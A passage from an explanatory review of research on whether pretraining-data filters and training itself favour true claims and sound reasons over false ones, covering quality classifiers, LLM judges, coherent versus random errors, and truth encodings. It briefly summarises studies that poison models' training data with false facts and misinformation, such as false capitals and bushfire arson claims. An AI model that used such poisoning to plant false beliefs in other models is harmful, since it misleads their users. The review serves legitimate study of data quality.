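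Zhang and colleagues also tested the scoring models separately from the pipelines, and the generated prose often scored better than real text. DCLM's classifier put 42.6% of the generated prose above the threshold, compared with 11.2% of real English pages from the unfiltered crawl. The FineWeb-Edu classifier gave it an average of 1.21 out of 5, slightly above the 1.14 for pages from FineWeb, though both averages are far below the usual cut-off of 3. The generated prose also had a lower median perplexity than FineWeb's pages (31 against 42), so a perplexity filter would have ranked it higher.

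Machine-written text tends to be predictable, which may partly explain this. A bad argument by a careless human writer might look different and score worse. The generated and real documents also differ in more than correctness, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of an error. But if these filters responded strongly to errors, a collection in which two-thirds of the documents are defective should have scored noticeably worse than clean text of the same kind, and it mostly didn't.

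### False claims in a filtered dataset

A simpler check is to search filtered data for a well-known false claim. In *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb*, Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025) built a search engine for training data and tried it on a version of FineWeb filtered for educational value, using a looser threshold of 2 instead of 3. One of the phrases they searched for was "vaccines cause autism". The top results included pages that refute the claim and pages that assert it, including one headlined "Japanese Data Show Vaccines Cause Autism".

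The writer of that page appeals to peer-reviewed medical papers, which could easily lead a rater looking for educational content to score it higher, even though its conclusion is false. Altemir Marinas and colleagues searched only a few randomly chosen parts of the dataset and listed the top matches, so they established that such pages get through but not how common they are. Their results also illustrate why a list of banned phrases would be a poor fix. Pages that correct the myth have to mention it, so the list would remove them too.

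Filters can also be insensitive to changes in part of a page. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found that replacing the reader comments on web pages only slightly reduced the share of pages that passed a set of filters, from 7.2% to 5.5%.

### Editing a page and scoring it again

The most direct test would be to take an ordinary page, insert an error without changing the style, and see whether the score falls. Nobody seems to have published such a test in 2025 or 2026. The closest experiment changed the style and kept the content.

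Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a language model rewrite 100,000 random FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia articles, with instructions to preserve the information and change only the presentation. They scored both versions with the FineWeb-Edu classifier and two similar classifiers from Nvidia. The average score rose with all three, by 0.30 to 0.43 points on the five-point scale. With a threshold of 3, roughly 5% to 7% of the pages went from rejected to accepted, depending on the classifier. The FineWeb-Edu score rose in all 26 subject areas into which they sorted the pages.

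A page's score can cross the threshold while its claims and reasons stay much the same, although the rewriting wasn't perfect and a clearer presentation might make a page better for teaching. The health page with the story about sweat and toxins would probably score higher if someone rewrote it as an encyclopedia entry and kept the story.

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz also traced part of the problem to the language model whose ratings the classifiers imitate. They asked students to rate 100 pages by the FineWeb-Edu criteria, with three students per page. The students' ratings averaged 0.77 points lower than Llama 3.1's. The researchers had picked pages whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the difference on typical pages may be smaller. All three classifiers are also built on a model that reads at most 512 tokens at a time. Unless the software scores a long page in pieces, an error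 after the first 512 tokens can't affect the score.

*Gaperon* (2025), a report on a family of French and English models, describes a similar experiment with benchmark questions. Researchers mixed 35 documents made from these questions into 99,965 web pages and ranked everything with four quality classifiers. DCLM's classifier put all the samples from MMLU and from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, in the top 5%. If a developer kept only the top 5% of pages, these questions would make up about 20 times as large a share of the training data. A researcher could test how filters treat errors in the same way, by mixing sound and unsound versions of the same pages into a large sample and comparing their rankings. Changing the claim in some versions and the supporting reason in others would show whether a filter responds to either one.

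The closest existing comparison is also from Zhang and colleagues. They took altered documents from earlier research on tampering with training data and compared how often these and their clean originals passed the filters. The pass rates differed by at most 6.4 percentage points, and the altered versions sometimes passed more often. Because the alterations were not ordinary mistakes, this is only weak evidence about how filters treat a false claim or a bad reason.

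### Language models as judges

A developer could instead ask a language model to check each page for errors. Zhang and colleagues gave six models the definitions of a defect that their three annotators had used. The models' agreement with the human labels, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.16 to 0.57. The annotators' agreement with each other was 0.92, measured by a version of kappa for more than two raters.

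If a model marked 68% of documents as defective, as the annotators did, a kappa of 0.57 would mean that it agreed with them on about 81% of documents, and a kappa of 0.16 would mean about 63%. Marking every document as defective would produce 68% agreement. The best of the six models was therefore useful but unreliable, and the worst was hardly better than guessing.

Larger models help somewhat. On the technical correctness label in *Essential-Web v1.0*, DeepSeek-V3 reached a kappa of about 0.6. The model that labelled the training data, which is about a twentieth of DeepSeek-V3's size, reached about 0.5. Technical correctness was still DeepSeek-V3's lowest score among the 12 categories, which averaged 0.80. Current models are much stronger than any of these, so they would probably do better on both tests.

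Compute is a separate obstacle. Essential-Web labelled 23.6 billion pages with a very small model, which took about 90,000 GPU-hours. In speed tests, that model processed about 70 pages per second on each GPU, while DeepSeek-V3 processed 0.54. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 would have needed about 12 million GPU-hours for the same pages. A developer could reduce this by using the large model only on pages that had passed filters that need less compute, or by training a small model to imitate it, though the small model would lose some of the large model's judgement.

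A judge also has to avoid being persuaded by the page it is judging. Zeng, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Worse than Zero-shot?*, studied a related problem in retrieval, where a system finds documents for a model to read before it answers. They collected 2,648 claims by US presidential candidates that professional fact-checkers had rated true or false, and 16,331 related Reddit posts. Eight models judged each claim with and without the posts. The prompts warned that the posts might be irrelevant or wrong.

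Without any posts, the models were right between 57% and 75% of the time. When the system searched the collection and supplied the closest match, every model's accuracy fell, by between 0.9 and 4.8 percentage points. When Zeng and colleagues supplied only posts they had labelled misleading, accuracy fell to between 27% and 46%, below the roughly 50% expected from guessing.

Much of that last drop results from how the posts were selected. Zeng and colleagues labelled a post misleading if GPT-4 gave the wrong verdict after reading it, so they had chosen posts that fool a language model. Still, the same posts fooled models from several other companies, and GPT-4o, a close relative of GPT-4, had the smallest relative drop of any model except the weakest one tested. The smaller drop from ordinary search results doesn't depend on those labels, and is probably a better guide to how often models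 are misled in practice.

Zeng and colleagues report that the misleading posts rarely contained outright falsehoods and misled models mainly through framing and omission. In one example, a model changed a correct verdict on a claim about 2010 because of a post about the beginning of the COVID-19 pandemic. The post could be accurate and still have no bearing on the claim. Similarly, the story about the uncle on the health page may be true and still be poor evidence that exercise protects the heart. A judge that treats any evidence on the same topic as support would accept that argument.

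Zeng and colleagues also gave 64 of the claims to four people. The two without special knowledge did better with the posts than without them, while the two experts did about equally well either way. Four people are too few for a general comparison with models, and the models tested date from 2023 to 2025. The task was also to judge a claim with a document's help rather than to judge the document itself.

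Pages of middling reliability may be especially hard to judge. *The Synthetic Web* (2026) describes an artificial internet for testing AI agents, in which each website has a credibility score between 0 and 1. In pilot experiments, models had trouble telling websites with scores between 0.4 and 0.6 from those with lower or higher scores. The designers left these websites out of their main tests because the results were too noisy. The scores apply to whole websites, but a mixed document poses a similar difficulty, since a judge has to give one rating to a page whose claims differ in reliability.

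### The case for the filters

A developer could reasonably reply that nobody designed these filters to check facts. They are meant to get more capability out of a given amount of training, and they seem to do that well, which can make them worth using even if they have no effect on how much of the text is true. Idahl and colleagues cite a result in which a model trained on FineWeb-Edu matched the MMLU score of a model trained on the next-best open dataset, with about an eighth of the tokens. The advantage may shrink with scale, since in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) models trained on unfiltered text overtook those trained on filtered text once they were large enough and had trained for long enough.

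The filters may also remove false claims indirectly. Nait Saada and colleagues argue that classifier filters help mainly by discarding the worst pages. Much of the worst material on the web is spam, such as advertisements for miracle cures, so removing it probably lowers the share of false claims. Idahl and colleagues found that Nemotron-CC pages in higher quality tiers were better written and more informative on average, though some marketing remained in the top tier.

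A filter could reduce the share of pages with false claims without checking any facts. Suppose that 20 of every 100 pages are spam, and that half of the spam pages and 10% of the other 80 contain a false health claim. In total, 18% of pages contain one. Now suppose that a filter keeps 2 of the spam pages and 40 of the ordinary ones, choosing within each group without regard to truth. About 5 of the 42 remaining pages, or 12%, contain a false health claim, so the share has fallen by a third.

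This indirect effect is compatible with the results of the direct tests, because those tests compared fluent text with other fluent text. News articles from unreliable outlets and polished technical prose are not spam, so removing spam wouldn't affect them. In the example, 10% of ordinary pages contain a false claim both before and after filtering. Mixed documents like the health page are mostly ordinary pages, so a filter that works by removing spam would leave their errors in the data.

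## Does training itself favour true claims over false ones?

Training seems to favour true claims only slightly, and only over some kinds of error. Large models can be trained on a lot of junk text without much harm, probably because they can distinguish it from ordinary text. They have more difficulty when some documents answer a question correctly and others answer it wrongly. In experiments with mathematical problems, models modestly favoured correct answers over errors that followed no pattern, but usually not over errors produced by a false rule that the training text applied consistently. A bad reason that many people repeat resembles the consistent false rule, so training probably does little to remove it.

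### Unfiltered text with enough compute

Filters usually help at ordinary compute budgets. *TBDFiltering* (2026) reports relative improvements of 1–5% over unfiltered data for models with 270 million to 4 billion parameters. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) instead studies filtering when compute is plentiful but text is limited. Its pools of 670 million to 10 billion tokens were sampled from Common Crawl, the public web archive behind most open datasets. The researchers made five filtered versions of the smallest pool and trained models with 15 million to 7 billion parameters, repeating the text many times where necessary.

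Filtered text was better for small models and short training runs, but models that were large enough and trained for long enough did best on the unfiltered pool. The researchers mainly measured next-token loss on text held back from training. The pattern was roughly the same but noisier on three question-answering benchmarks.

The strict DCLM filter was at a disadvantage in this comparison because it kept only about 2% of the pool, or roughly 13 million tokens, which leaves a large model very little to learn from. The researchers therefore tried again with 100 million tokens of DCLM text. With enough parameters and training, models trained on the unfiltered pool still did better, but the pool was still nearly seven times as large. The result suggests that a large model gains more from extra text of mixed quality than from rereading a small amount of good text, not that the bad text is as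 useful per token.

The larger the pool, the more training a model needed on all of it to overtake one trained on text filtered with RefinedWeb, a widely used set of cleaning rules. A model with 1 billion parameters needed about one pass over a pool of 670 million tokens, three passes over 2 billion tokens and ten passes over 10 billion. These amount to 0.67, 6 and 100 billion training tokens, so a pool 15 times as large needed about 150 times as much training. A model with 80 million parameters overtook its filtered counterpart on the smallest pool but not on the largest.

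The researchers then extended the trend to the full crawl of 240 trillion tokens, estimating compute as

C = 6MN

where M is the number of parameters and N is the number of training tokens. They made one estimate assuming 600 training tokens per parameter and another assuming four passes over the text. Both put the crossover near 10³⁰ operations, about 2,000 times the figure they cite for today's largest pretraining runs (5 × 10²⁶). Under the first assumption, this would mean a model with roughly 17 trillion parameters reading the whole crawl about 40 times. A forecast they cite has the largest runs reaching 10²⁹ operations by 2030.

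This extends a trend to a pool 24,000 times as large as any they tested, so the exact number deserves little confidence. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes independent evidence for the same general trend. That project used a filter that ranks pages by their similarity to benchmark questions, and no model read the text more than once. The best share of the text to keep rose from the top 3% at 10²⁰ operations to the top 30% at 10²³, roughly following

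F = 4 × 10⁻⁵ × C^0.25

where F is the percentage kept. If this curve continued, F would reach 100% at about 4 × 10²⁵ operations, far below 10³⁰. The two projects used different filters and starting text, and the researchers behind the second caution that their curve may not hold at extreme scales. Both results suggest that filters should become looser as compute grows, but they give very different ideas of when filtering stops being worthwhile. Up to 10²² operations, filtering helped a lot: models trained on unfiltered text needed 4.7 times as much compute to reach the same benchmark scores.

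### Odd inputs and wrong answers

A model can benefit from unfiltered text without being any good at picking out the true claims in it. In some of the *Bitter Lesson* experiments, the researchers added junk that was neither true nor false, either random text or documents with shuffled word order. In one test, they added twice as much shuffled text as there was text in the original pool. A 330-million-parameter model trained on this mixture had a lower average loss on normal web text than one trained on the pool alone. The researchers leave open why junk helps. Shuffled documents might still carry useful information, such as which words tend to occur together, or they might just stop the model from memorising the pool.

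The advantage disappeared when the researchers measured the loss on only the first token of each document. No earlier words show whether the document is shuffled, so the model's prediction has to cover both possibilities. A few words later the difference is obvious, and the model can predict each kind of text separately.

The researchers illustrate this with a very simple model, a matrix that maps inputs to outputs. Its rank, r, limits how many independent patterns it can store. If the data come from several tasks whose inputs are completely separate, the lowest error the matrix can reach is

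error = σ²_(r+1) + … + σ²_ρ + noise

Here σ_j is the strength of the j-th strongest pattern, and ρ is the number of patterns in the data. If r is at least ρ, only the noise is left, so learning the junk doesn't displace anything useful. With a smaller r, the matrix cannot hold the weakest patterns, and strong patterns in the junk can displace useful ones.

This argument works only if a model can tell the inputs apart. It can't do that for the bad reasons on the health page, since the same words, "exercise lowers the risk of heart disease because", can come before a true mechanism or a false one.

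The researchers distinguish junk from wrong answers to ordinary questions. If x is the text so far and y is what comes next, junk mostly changes p(x), the mix of inputs a model encounters. They think language models tolerate this well. Wrong answers change p(y | x), which can do real harm. For example, they expect that a model would learn the wrong capital of France if it read "The capital of France is Copenhagen" often enough.

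In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) continued training eight existing models on text containing 1,000 statements of a false capital for each chosen country, such as "The capital of France is Berlin". Afterwards, the models gave the false capital a higher probability than the true one in 95.8% to 100% of direct comparisons, even though they had presumably read the true capitals many times in pretraining. The effect was smaller when the models had to use the fact indirectly. In a guessing game based on yes-or-no questions about groups of cities, the models chose the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than before.

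### How often web pages get the answer wrong

Wrong answers matter less if they are rare, and *Bitter Lesson* argues that they are. The researchers chose MMLU subjects with distinctive keywords and searched the crawl for pages containing those keywords. GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, then classified each page as supporting the benchmark's answer, refuting it, merely related or unrelated. The table gives the average number of pages in each category.

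| MMLU subject | Support | Refute | Related | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World religions | 5.89 | 0.00 | 13.22 | 7.50 |
| Astronomy | 2.03 | 0.14 | 10.14 | 17.41 |
| College biology | 2.67 | 0.17 | 11.07 | 13.40 |
| Medical genetics | 2.80 | 0.23 | 14.30 | 11.23 |

Supporting pages outnumbered refuting ones by at least 12 to 1, though most pages did neither. The researchers call this a very brief study. Subjects with rare keywords also tend to be technical, so they probably attract fewer popular myths than diet or exercise.

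More importantly for mixed documents, GPT-5 mini didn't evaluate the reasons the pages gave. A page with the right answer and a bogus explanation, like the health page, would count as support.

The researchers also worked out when a filter should help. They treat a well-trained model as taking a vote among the training texts most similar to the question, with closer matches counting for more. If a share p of the vote goes to the right answer, the model gives that answer a probability of p. Now suppose a filter keeps a fraction a of the texts with the right answer and a fraction b of those with a wrong one. Their result implies that the probability becomes

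p′ = p / (p + (1 − p) × b/a)

For medical genetics, if every page that takes a side counts equally, p is 2.80/(2.80 + 0.23), or about 0.92. A filter that removed half of the wrong pages and none of the right ones would raise p to only 0.96, so there is little to gain from filtering on such questions.

p could be much lower for reasons than for benchmark answers. Suppose that only 30% of the pages explaining why exercise protects the heart give a sound reason. A filter that passed sound and unsound explanations equally often would have b/a = 1 and leave p at 0.3. If it passed unsound explanations only a tenth as often, p would rise to about 0.81. Filters could therefore raise p much more for reasons than for benchmark answers, but only if they passed bad reasons less often than good ones. Common filters barely distinguished reliable from unreliable news, so their b/a for fluent explanations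 is probably close to 1.

### Training on a right and a wrong solution to each problem

The voting formula does not favour true claims over false ones. With equal numbers of right and wrong texts, it predicts a probability of 0.5 for the right answer. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tested whether real models give the right answer a higher probability than that.

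Krestnikov generated 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each problem appeared in the training text twice, once with a correct step-by-step solution and once with a wrong one in the same format.

One set of training text had random errors, which follow no shared rule. Another had coherent errors, which come from one false rule applied to every problem of a type. For example, 3(2x + 5) − 4x simplifies to 2x + 15. A random slip in the last step might give 2x + 11. A coherent error might come from the false rule a(b + c) = ab + c, which turns 3(2x + 5) into 6x + 5 and gives a final answer of 2x + 5. The same mistake appears in every problem of this type, so the model can learn it as a method.

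Researchers often test for a preference for truth by comparing a correct answer with a single wrong one. This is misleading when errors can take many forms. In Krestnikov's main test, a problem had 12 possible wrong solutions on average. A model that can't predict which error will appear might give the correct solution a probability of 0.5 and split the rest evenly among the 12 wrong ones, at about 0.042 each. The correct solution would then be 12 times as likely as any single wrong one, so the model would pass every pairwise comparison. But it would still produce a wrong solution half the time.

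Krestnikov's alternative is to add up all the wrong solutions that the error generator could have produced:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σ_i P(false_i))

P(correct) is the probability the model assigns to the whole correct solution after reading the problem, and P(false_i) is the probability it assigns to the i-th wrong one. For the imaginary model, the share is 0.5/(0.5 + 12 × 0.042), which is about 0.5 however many forms the error takes. A share above 50% indicates a real preference for the correct solution.

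Krestnikov trained models of four sizes from scratch, with four runs for each size and type of error. All the numbers in the table are percentages.

| Parameters | Share against all possible random errors | Share against only the random error in the training text | Pairwise comparisons won, random errors | Share against the coherent error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6 | 65.5 | 71.7 | 43.5 |
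| 12 million | 31.6 | 76.0 | 84.1 | 45.8 |
| 26 million | 44.1 | 80.3 | 89.2 | 46.4 |
| 86 million | 59.0 | 77.6 | 87.4 | 48.8 |

At 86 million parameters, the model assigned 59.0% of the probability to the correct solution, 9 points above an even split. Roughly 17% went to the wrong solution in the training text and 24% to wrong solutions that the model had never read. Two simpler measures exclude these unread solutions, which makes the advantage look larger. It is 27.6 points when the correct solution is compared only with the error in the training text, and 37.4 points when measured by pairwise win rate.

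In a second test with a different problem generator, the share was 59.4% at the same model size, and the preference already appeared at 12 million parameters. The preference seems real but modest. It also didn't shrink when each correct solution came with four different random errors. The correct solution then kept 36.1% of the probability, compared with the 20% that frequency alone would predict.

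The low shares for the smaller models don't mean that they favour errors, because a model that can't do the arithmetic spreads probability over wrong answers even if its training text contained none. Krestnikov also trained models on error-free text and scored the correct answer to each problem against 18 wrong ones. The correct answer had 99.7% of the probability in the largest model but only 64.1% in the smallest.

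Pairwise results can still matter for what a model writes. If software always picks the most likely next token, it can produce a correct solution because the wrong ones split the remaining probability. When Krestnikov had the 86-million-parameter models solve problems this way, those trained on random errors got 52.8% right and those trained on coherent errors got 35.5%. Scattered errors are therefore less harmful in practice than the share alone would suggest.

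### When the errors follow a rule

The correct solution had no advantage over coherent errors at any of the four sizes. Its share ranged from 43.5% to 48.8%, falling below 50% because the false solutions were slightly shorter on average and every extra token lowers the probability of a text. On problems where both solutions had the same length, the share was between 46.7% and 49.3%. Each problem has only one coherent wrong solution, so these results can't come from probability being split among several errors.

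In a related test, larger models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters did no better, favouring the correct version over coherent errors in 49.3% to 50.7% of pairs. Krestnikov also tested ordinary prose by consistently replacing names in Wikipedia paragraphs, so that "France", for instance, always became "Japan". Models trained on equal amounts of original and altered text favoured the original in 45.9% to 48.7% of pairs.

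When training doesn't favour the truth, models favour the more common version. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, the smallest models favoured the false solution in 72% of pairs, and at 80% they favoured it in 90%. A coherent falsehood can therefore become the model's usual answer if it appears in a majority of the relevant text, and even when it is only as common as the truth, the model doesn't favour the truth.

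Krestnikov's next experiment suggests that predictability is the deciding factor. It used a fixed list of wrong answers for each problem, about 17.5 on average, and varied only the method of choosing among them for the training text. In one version the choice was random. In another, the last digit of a number in the problem determined which of ten fixed amounts was added to a product. To use made-up numbers, if a last digit of 3 means adding 7, the text gives 23 × 14 as 329 instead of 322, and a model can learn to predict this error.

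With random choices, the correct answer's share was between 54.5% and 56.8% for models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters. With the last-digit rule, it fell to between 43.1% and 44.7%. Krestnikov also tried rules that depended on two or three digits, which are harder to learn, and the share was between 47.6% and 49.2%.

A share below 50% probably doesn't indicate a preference for falsehood. At 474 million parameters, the correct answer still had 65.1% of the probability when Krestnikov compared it with only the wrong answer that the rule selected. The other wrong answers on the list brought the overall share below half. These models may just have been less confident in the arithmetic, and the two versions also used different problems. The experiment is weaker evidence that models come to favour predictable errors than that such errors take more probability from the correct answer.

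### A withdrawn explanation and an exception

The word "compression" in the paper's title refers to an explanation that Krestnikov no longer claims to have established. A model that predicts text well can also be used to compress it, so training is in a sense a search for short descriptions. One true rule covers thousands of correct solutions, but random errors have to be memorised one by one. If this explained the preference for truth, false systems that take longer to describe should lose more probability.

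In the first version of the paper, the correct solution's pairwise win rate rose from 47% to 79% when two false rules, assigned to problems at random, replaced a single one. The correct solution's share of the probability barely moved, from 47.9% to 47.8%. The wrong side had the same total probability as before, but it was now divided between two answers, so each was easier to beat. The higher win rate had looked like strong evidence that training favours true claims, and Krestnikov originally attributed it to the need to store which rule went with which problem.

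A second experiment varied the number of constants a false rule had to store, from 1 to 64. At 86 million parameters, the correct answer's share rose from 55.6% to 71.8% when compared with only the single error in the text, as the compression account predicts. Its share fell slightly, from 55.6% to 51.3%, when compared with all the possible errors. Krestnikov now presents compression as the motivation for the experiments and doesn't claim to have measured it as a mechanism.

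The same experiment produced an exception to the main result. When there was only one constant to store, the false rule added the same amount to the first product in every problem, which made it completely coherent. The correct answer should then have had no advantage, but its share was 55.6% in the largest models and 62.6% in the smallest. This may be partly because the rule corrupted only the first multiplication and left the later steps correct, but Krestnikov offers no tested explanation.

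Coherent errors also lost more often when Krestnikov added checks that tied the problems' answers to other kinds of mathematics. Correct solutions then won between 60.5% and 70.9% of pairwise comparisons against a coherent error, up from roughly 50%. A false rule may therefore do worse when it conflicts with other parts of the training text. Krestnikov didn't calculate the share for this test, so the evidence is weaker than for the main results.

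### Truth and plausibility in a full pretraining run

Krestnikov's models are small by current standards, and a larger model that has read trillions of tokens might have a better sense of what is true. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested versions of the OLMo 3 models saved at different points in pretraining. They gave each version some labelled examples of obviously true and obviously false claims, then asked it to label claims that sound false but are true, or sound true but are false. One of the true claims was "A day on Mercury lasts longer than a year on Mercury". A model that had learned to label claims by how plausible they sound would get these wrong.

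Accuracy on this test repeatedly jumped up and down between saved versions of the model instead of rising steadily with more pretraining, while scores on standard benchmarks stayed stable. Averaging several neighbouring versions reduced such jumps on a related test but didn't remove them.

The test measures how a model labels claims after a few examples, not which claims it would write unprompted. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that a model gradually comes to favour true claims as it trains on more text.

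### Popular bad reasons as coherent errors

The *Bitter Lesson* result looks much more optimistic than Krestnikov's, but the two are compatible because they concern different kinds of bad data. A model can recognise shuffled text within a few words, and a large model has the capacity to learn it separately. In Krestnikov's experiments, the same problem appears with both a right and a wrong solution, so recognising the problem doesn't help. The voting formula from *Bitter Lesson* even predicts Krestnikov's main result for coherent errors, a share of about 50% when both versions are equally common. The studies also use different measures, since next-token loss doesn't depend on whether the text is true.

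Neither study tested true claims with unsound justifications, so extending their results to bad reasons is an inference. "Sweat flushes toxins from the blood" is a stock explanation that could appear in much the same form on pages about running, saunas and hot yoga. It is predictable from the topic, like Krestnikov's false rule. The argument from one relative is closer to a random error, because the details change from page to page. One writer mentions an uncle who lived to 95, and another a grandmother who ran marathons.

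Suppose 100 pages complete the sentence "Exercise protects the heart because". On 40 pages the reason is lower blood pressure, on 35 it is sweating out toxins, and on each of the other 25 it is a different anecdote. A model that matched these frequencies would give the true reason a probability of 0.40, the toxin story 0.35 and each anecdote 0.01. The anecdotes have a combined probability of 0.25, but no single one is likely to appear in the model's answer. The toxin story is almost as likely as the truth, and six more pages could put it ahead. All 100 pages would still count as support for the claim that exercise protects the heart.

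Real bad reasons could survive training better or worse than this. The errors in Krestnikov's study usually led to wrong final answers, whereas the toxin story leads to a true one, so a page that argues against the conclusion doesn't help correct the story. But the story also conflicts with accurate pages about the liver and kidneys, and those pages might weaken it if the result with mathematical cross-checks carries over to prose.

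The closest experiment on real misinformation is also by Tian and Rizoiu. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts reported that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson in New South Wales. Police had actually taken legal action against 183 people and charged only 24 of them with deliberately lighting fires. The posts therefore misstated both the number of arson arrests and what most of the people had allegedly done. Tian and Rizoiu trained a model on 100 passages from such posts, mixed into other text, and asked it 12 questions about the fires in each of three runs. It asserted arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 after training on corrected posts and 1 after training on neutral text. Only 7 of the 15 gave the figure of 183, and others gave 133, 18 or 13, so the model repeated the false claim more often than the number.

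They then varied the number and the wording separately. When the passages gave the correct figure of 24 but called it "arrests for arson", the model asserted arson arrests in 7 of 12 answers. When they gave 183 with the same wording, it did so in 8 of 12. When the wording was about charges, it never did so with either number. A fact-checker who looked only at the figure would have approved the passages with the correct 24, even though the model learned the false account from them.

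This only partly matches the health page. The false part described what police had done, not a reason for believing a true claim. There were only 12 answers per version, and the passages were concentrated in a short run of further training, whereas in pretraining a false explanation usually competes with accurate ones spread across many other pages.

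## Does a model judge a claim by the text around it?

A model does this to some extent. It gives a correct answer a lower probability when the sentences before it are false, and in small experiments models have made more use of statements that carried a mark of reliability. On the health page, the six sound claims could lead a model to give the two bad reasons more weight, or the bad reasons could lead it to give the sound claims less. Nobody seems to have tested this on ordinary web pages, and in the closest test with realistic documents, credible-looking sources made almost no difference.

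### Why tracking reliability would lower the loss

A model that only counted how often each answer appears would weight every text equally. It could predict better if it also inferred what kind of text it was processing, since an early error may be a clue to what comes later. For example, a writer who calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to also claim that the Earth is flat.

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes the truth co-occurrence hypothesis, which holds that true statements tend to appear beside other true statements, and false ones beside other false ones. The hypothesis is meant to explain an earlier finding about activations, the lists of numbers that a model computes as it reads. A single plane through the space of activations can separate true statements from false ones on very different subjects,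 such as "2 + 2 = 4" from "The capital city of France is Rome". Pretraining text doesn't label statements as true or false, so something else must produce this separation.

One test of whether falsehoods cluster used 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled events as certainly true or certainly false. About 2.1% of the events were labelled false. If one event in an article had this label, the chance that another did was about 4.3%, roughly double. But these labels record whether the article presents an event as having happened, so an accurate report that talks did not take place would contain a "false" event. The result is therefore only weak evidence that false claims appear together, and it is not evidence about whether bad reasons do.

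### A toy world of true and false texts

To see whether co-occurrence alone could teach a model to track truth, Ravfogel and colleagues built an artificial language in which every text has four tokens:

x y x′ y′

Here x and x′ are subjects, and y and y′ are attributes. For example, a text might read "France's capital, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". Each subject x has one correct attribute, g(x). With probability ρ, both attributes in a text are correct. Otherwise, the generator picks both at random from A, the list of all attributes, so both are almost certainly wrong.

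Suppose a model has memorised every fact but ignores the first pair when it predicts the last token. The best it can do is to give the correct attribute the probability

p(y′ = g(x′)) = ρ + (1 − ρ)/|A|

where |A| is the number of attributes. A model that checks the first pair can do better. After a correct pair it can give the correct attribute a probability of 1, and after a wrong pair it can spread its probability evenly. When the list of attributes is long, this lowers the average loss on the last token by about

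H(ρ) = −ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ)

The saving is 0.69 if half of the texts are true and 0.056 if 99% are.

This calculation assumes that the two pairs are always both true or both false, but a mixed document contains both true and false statements. If half of all statements were true and the second pair matched the first in truth only 75% of the time, the saving would be about 0.13 instead of 0.69. The more mixed documents there are, the less a model gains from treating a whole page as reliable or unreliable.

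### How one layer can detect a false statement

Ravfogel and colleagues then worked out how a very small transformer could do the checking. A transformer is the kind of neural network behind most language models. Its attention mechanism lets it combine information from earlier tokens, and in this simplified version it just averages them. The network works as follows:

1. When it reads a subject, it adds the memorised attribute to a running total and subtracts the subject.
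2. When it reads an attribute, it subtracts that attribute and adds the subject to which it belongs.
3. If the pair is correct, these terms cancel. "France's capital" adds Paris, and "Paris" subtracts it again. If the text has "Rome" instead, the network is left with Paris minus Rome, along with a similar mismatch between the subjects.
4. A normalisation step rescales the total to a fixed length. After a correct pair there is little left over, so the memorised answer to the next question takes up most of the total and the prediction is confident. After a wrong pair, the leftovers crowd that answer out.

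In symbols, the contribution of the first pair is

ζ(x, y) = −α₁e_x + α₂e_(g⁻¹(y)) + β₁u_(g(x)) − β₂u_y

where e stands for a subject, u for a predicted attribute, g⁻¹(y) for the subject to which y belongs, and the α and β values are positive numbers set by training. If all four are 1, ζ has a length of 0 after a correct pair and 2 after a wrong one. Ravfogel and colleagues proved that this difference, once normalised, is enough for a plane to separate true texts from false ones.

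The network only compares the text with what it has memorised. In this world, the true attribute is the one that the training text most often gives for a subject, and false attributes are random errors. If most pages said that sweat flushes toxins from the blood, a mechanism of this kind would treat that claim as true and would treat a correct account of the kidneys as a sign that a page is unreliable.

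### Facts first, then truth

In the main training experiments, the network also learned its own attention pattern and token representations. The data had 512 subjects and 512 attributes, and 99% of the texts were true. The network learned in two phases. Within 1,000 batches, it had memorised the facts and gave the correct attribute a probability close to 1, even in false texts, where that attribute almost never came next. After about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million texts, a simple classifier could suddenly tell true texts from false ones by the network's activations. At about the same time, the network became less confident after a false pair.

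The delay makes sense, because a network can't use a fact to judge a text until it has learned the fact. The second phase started later as the share of true texts increased. It still occurred when 99.9% of the texts were true, but not at 100%, where the network had no false texts to learn from.

Ravfogel and colleagues saw the same two phases when they trained small transformers on pairs of ordinary English sentences, although each model learned only one type of fact, such as where people work. They also had Llama 3 8B, which was trained on real text, complete statements about which language a person speaks. The probability of the correct language fell by a factor of about 4.5 when two false statements, rather than two true ones, preceded the statement.

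They then took the average difference between the model's activations for true and false statements and added three times that difference to the activations at one layer. This tended to raise the probability of the correct language, even after false statements. The direction of this difference, which separates true from false statements, therefore seems to affect what the model predicts.

Two false sentences of the same kind are a strong hint, though, and a model could treat them as examples of a game of naming the wrong language, without inferring anything about the writer's reliability. The effect of context also seems to have limits. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that a model can represent a statement as factual at the start of a conversation and as non-factual by the end, but that this mainly happens to statements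 relevant to the conversation. The representation of generic information generally stays the same. An odd claim about sweat might therefore affect how a model treats other claims about exercise but not how it treats claims about geography.

### Truthful and untruthful personas

The idea that models group texts by reliability predates this toy model. In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) suggested that a model learns personas, which are clusters of sources with similar beliefs and ways of writing. The BBC and the *New York Times* might belong to one cluster. A model that recognises the cluster can continue a text as its members would.

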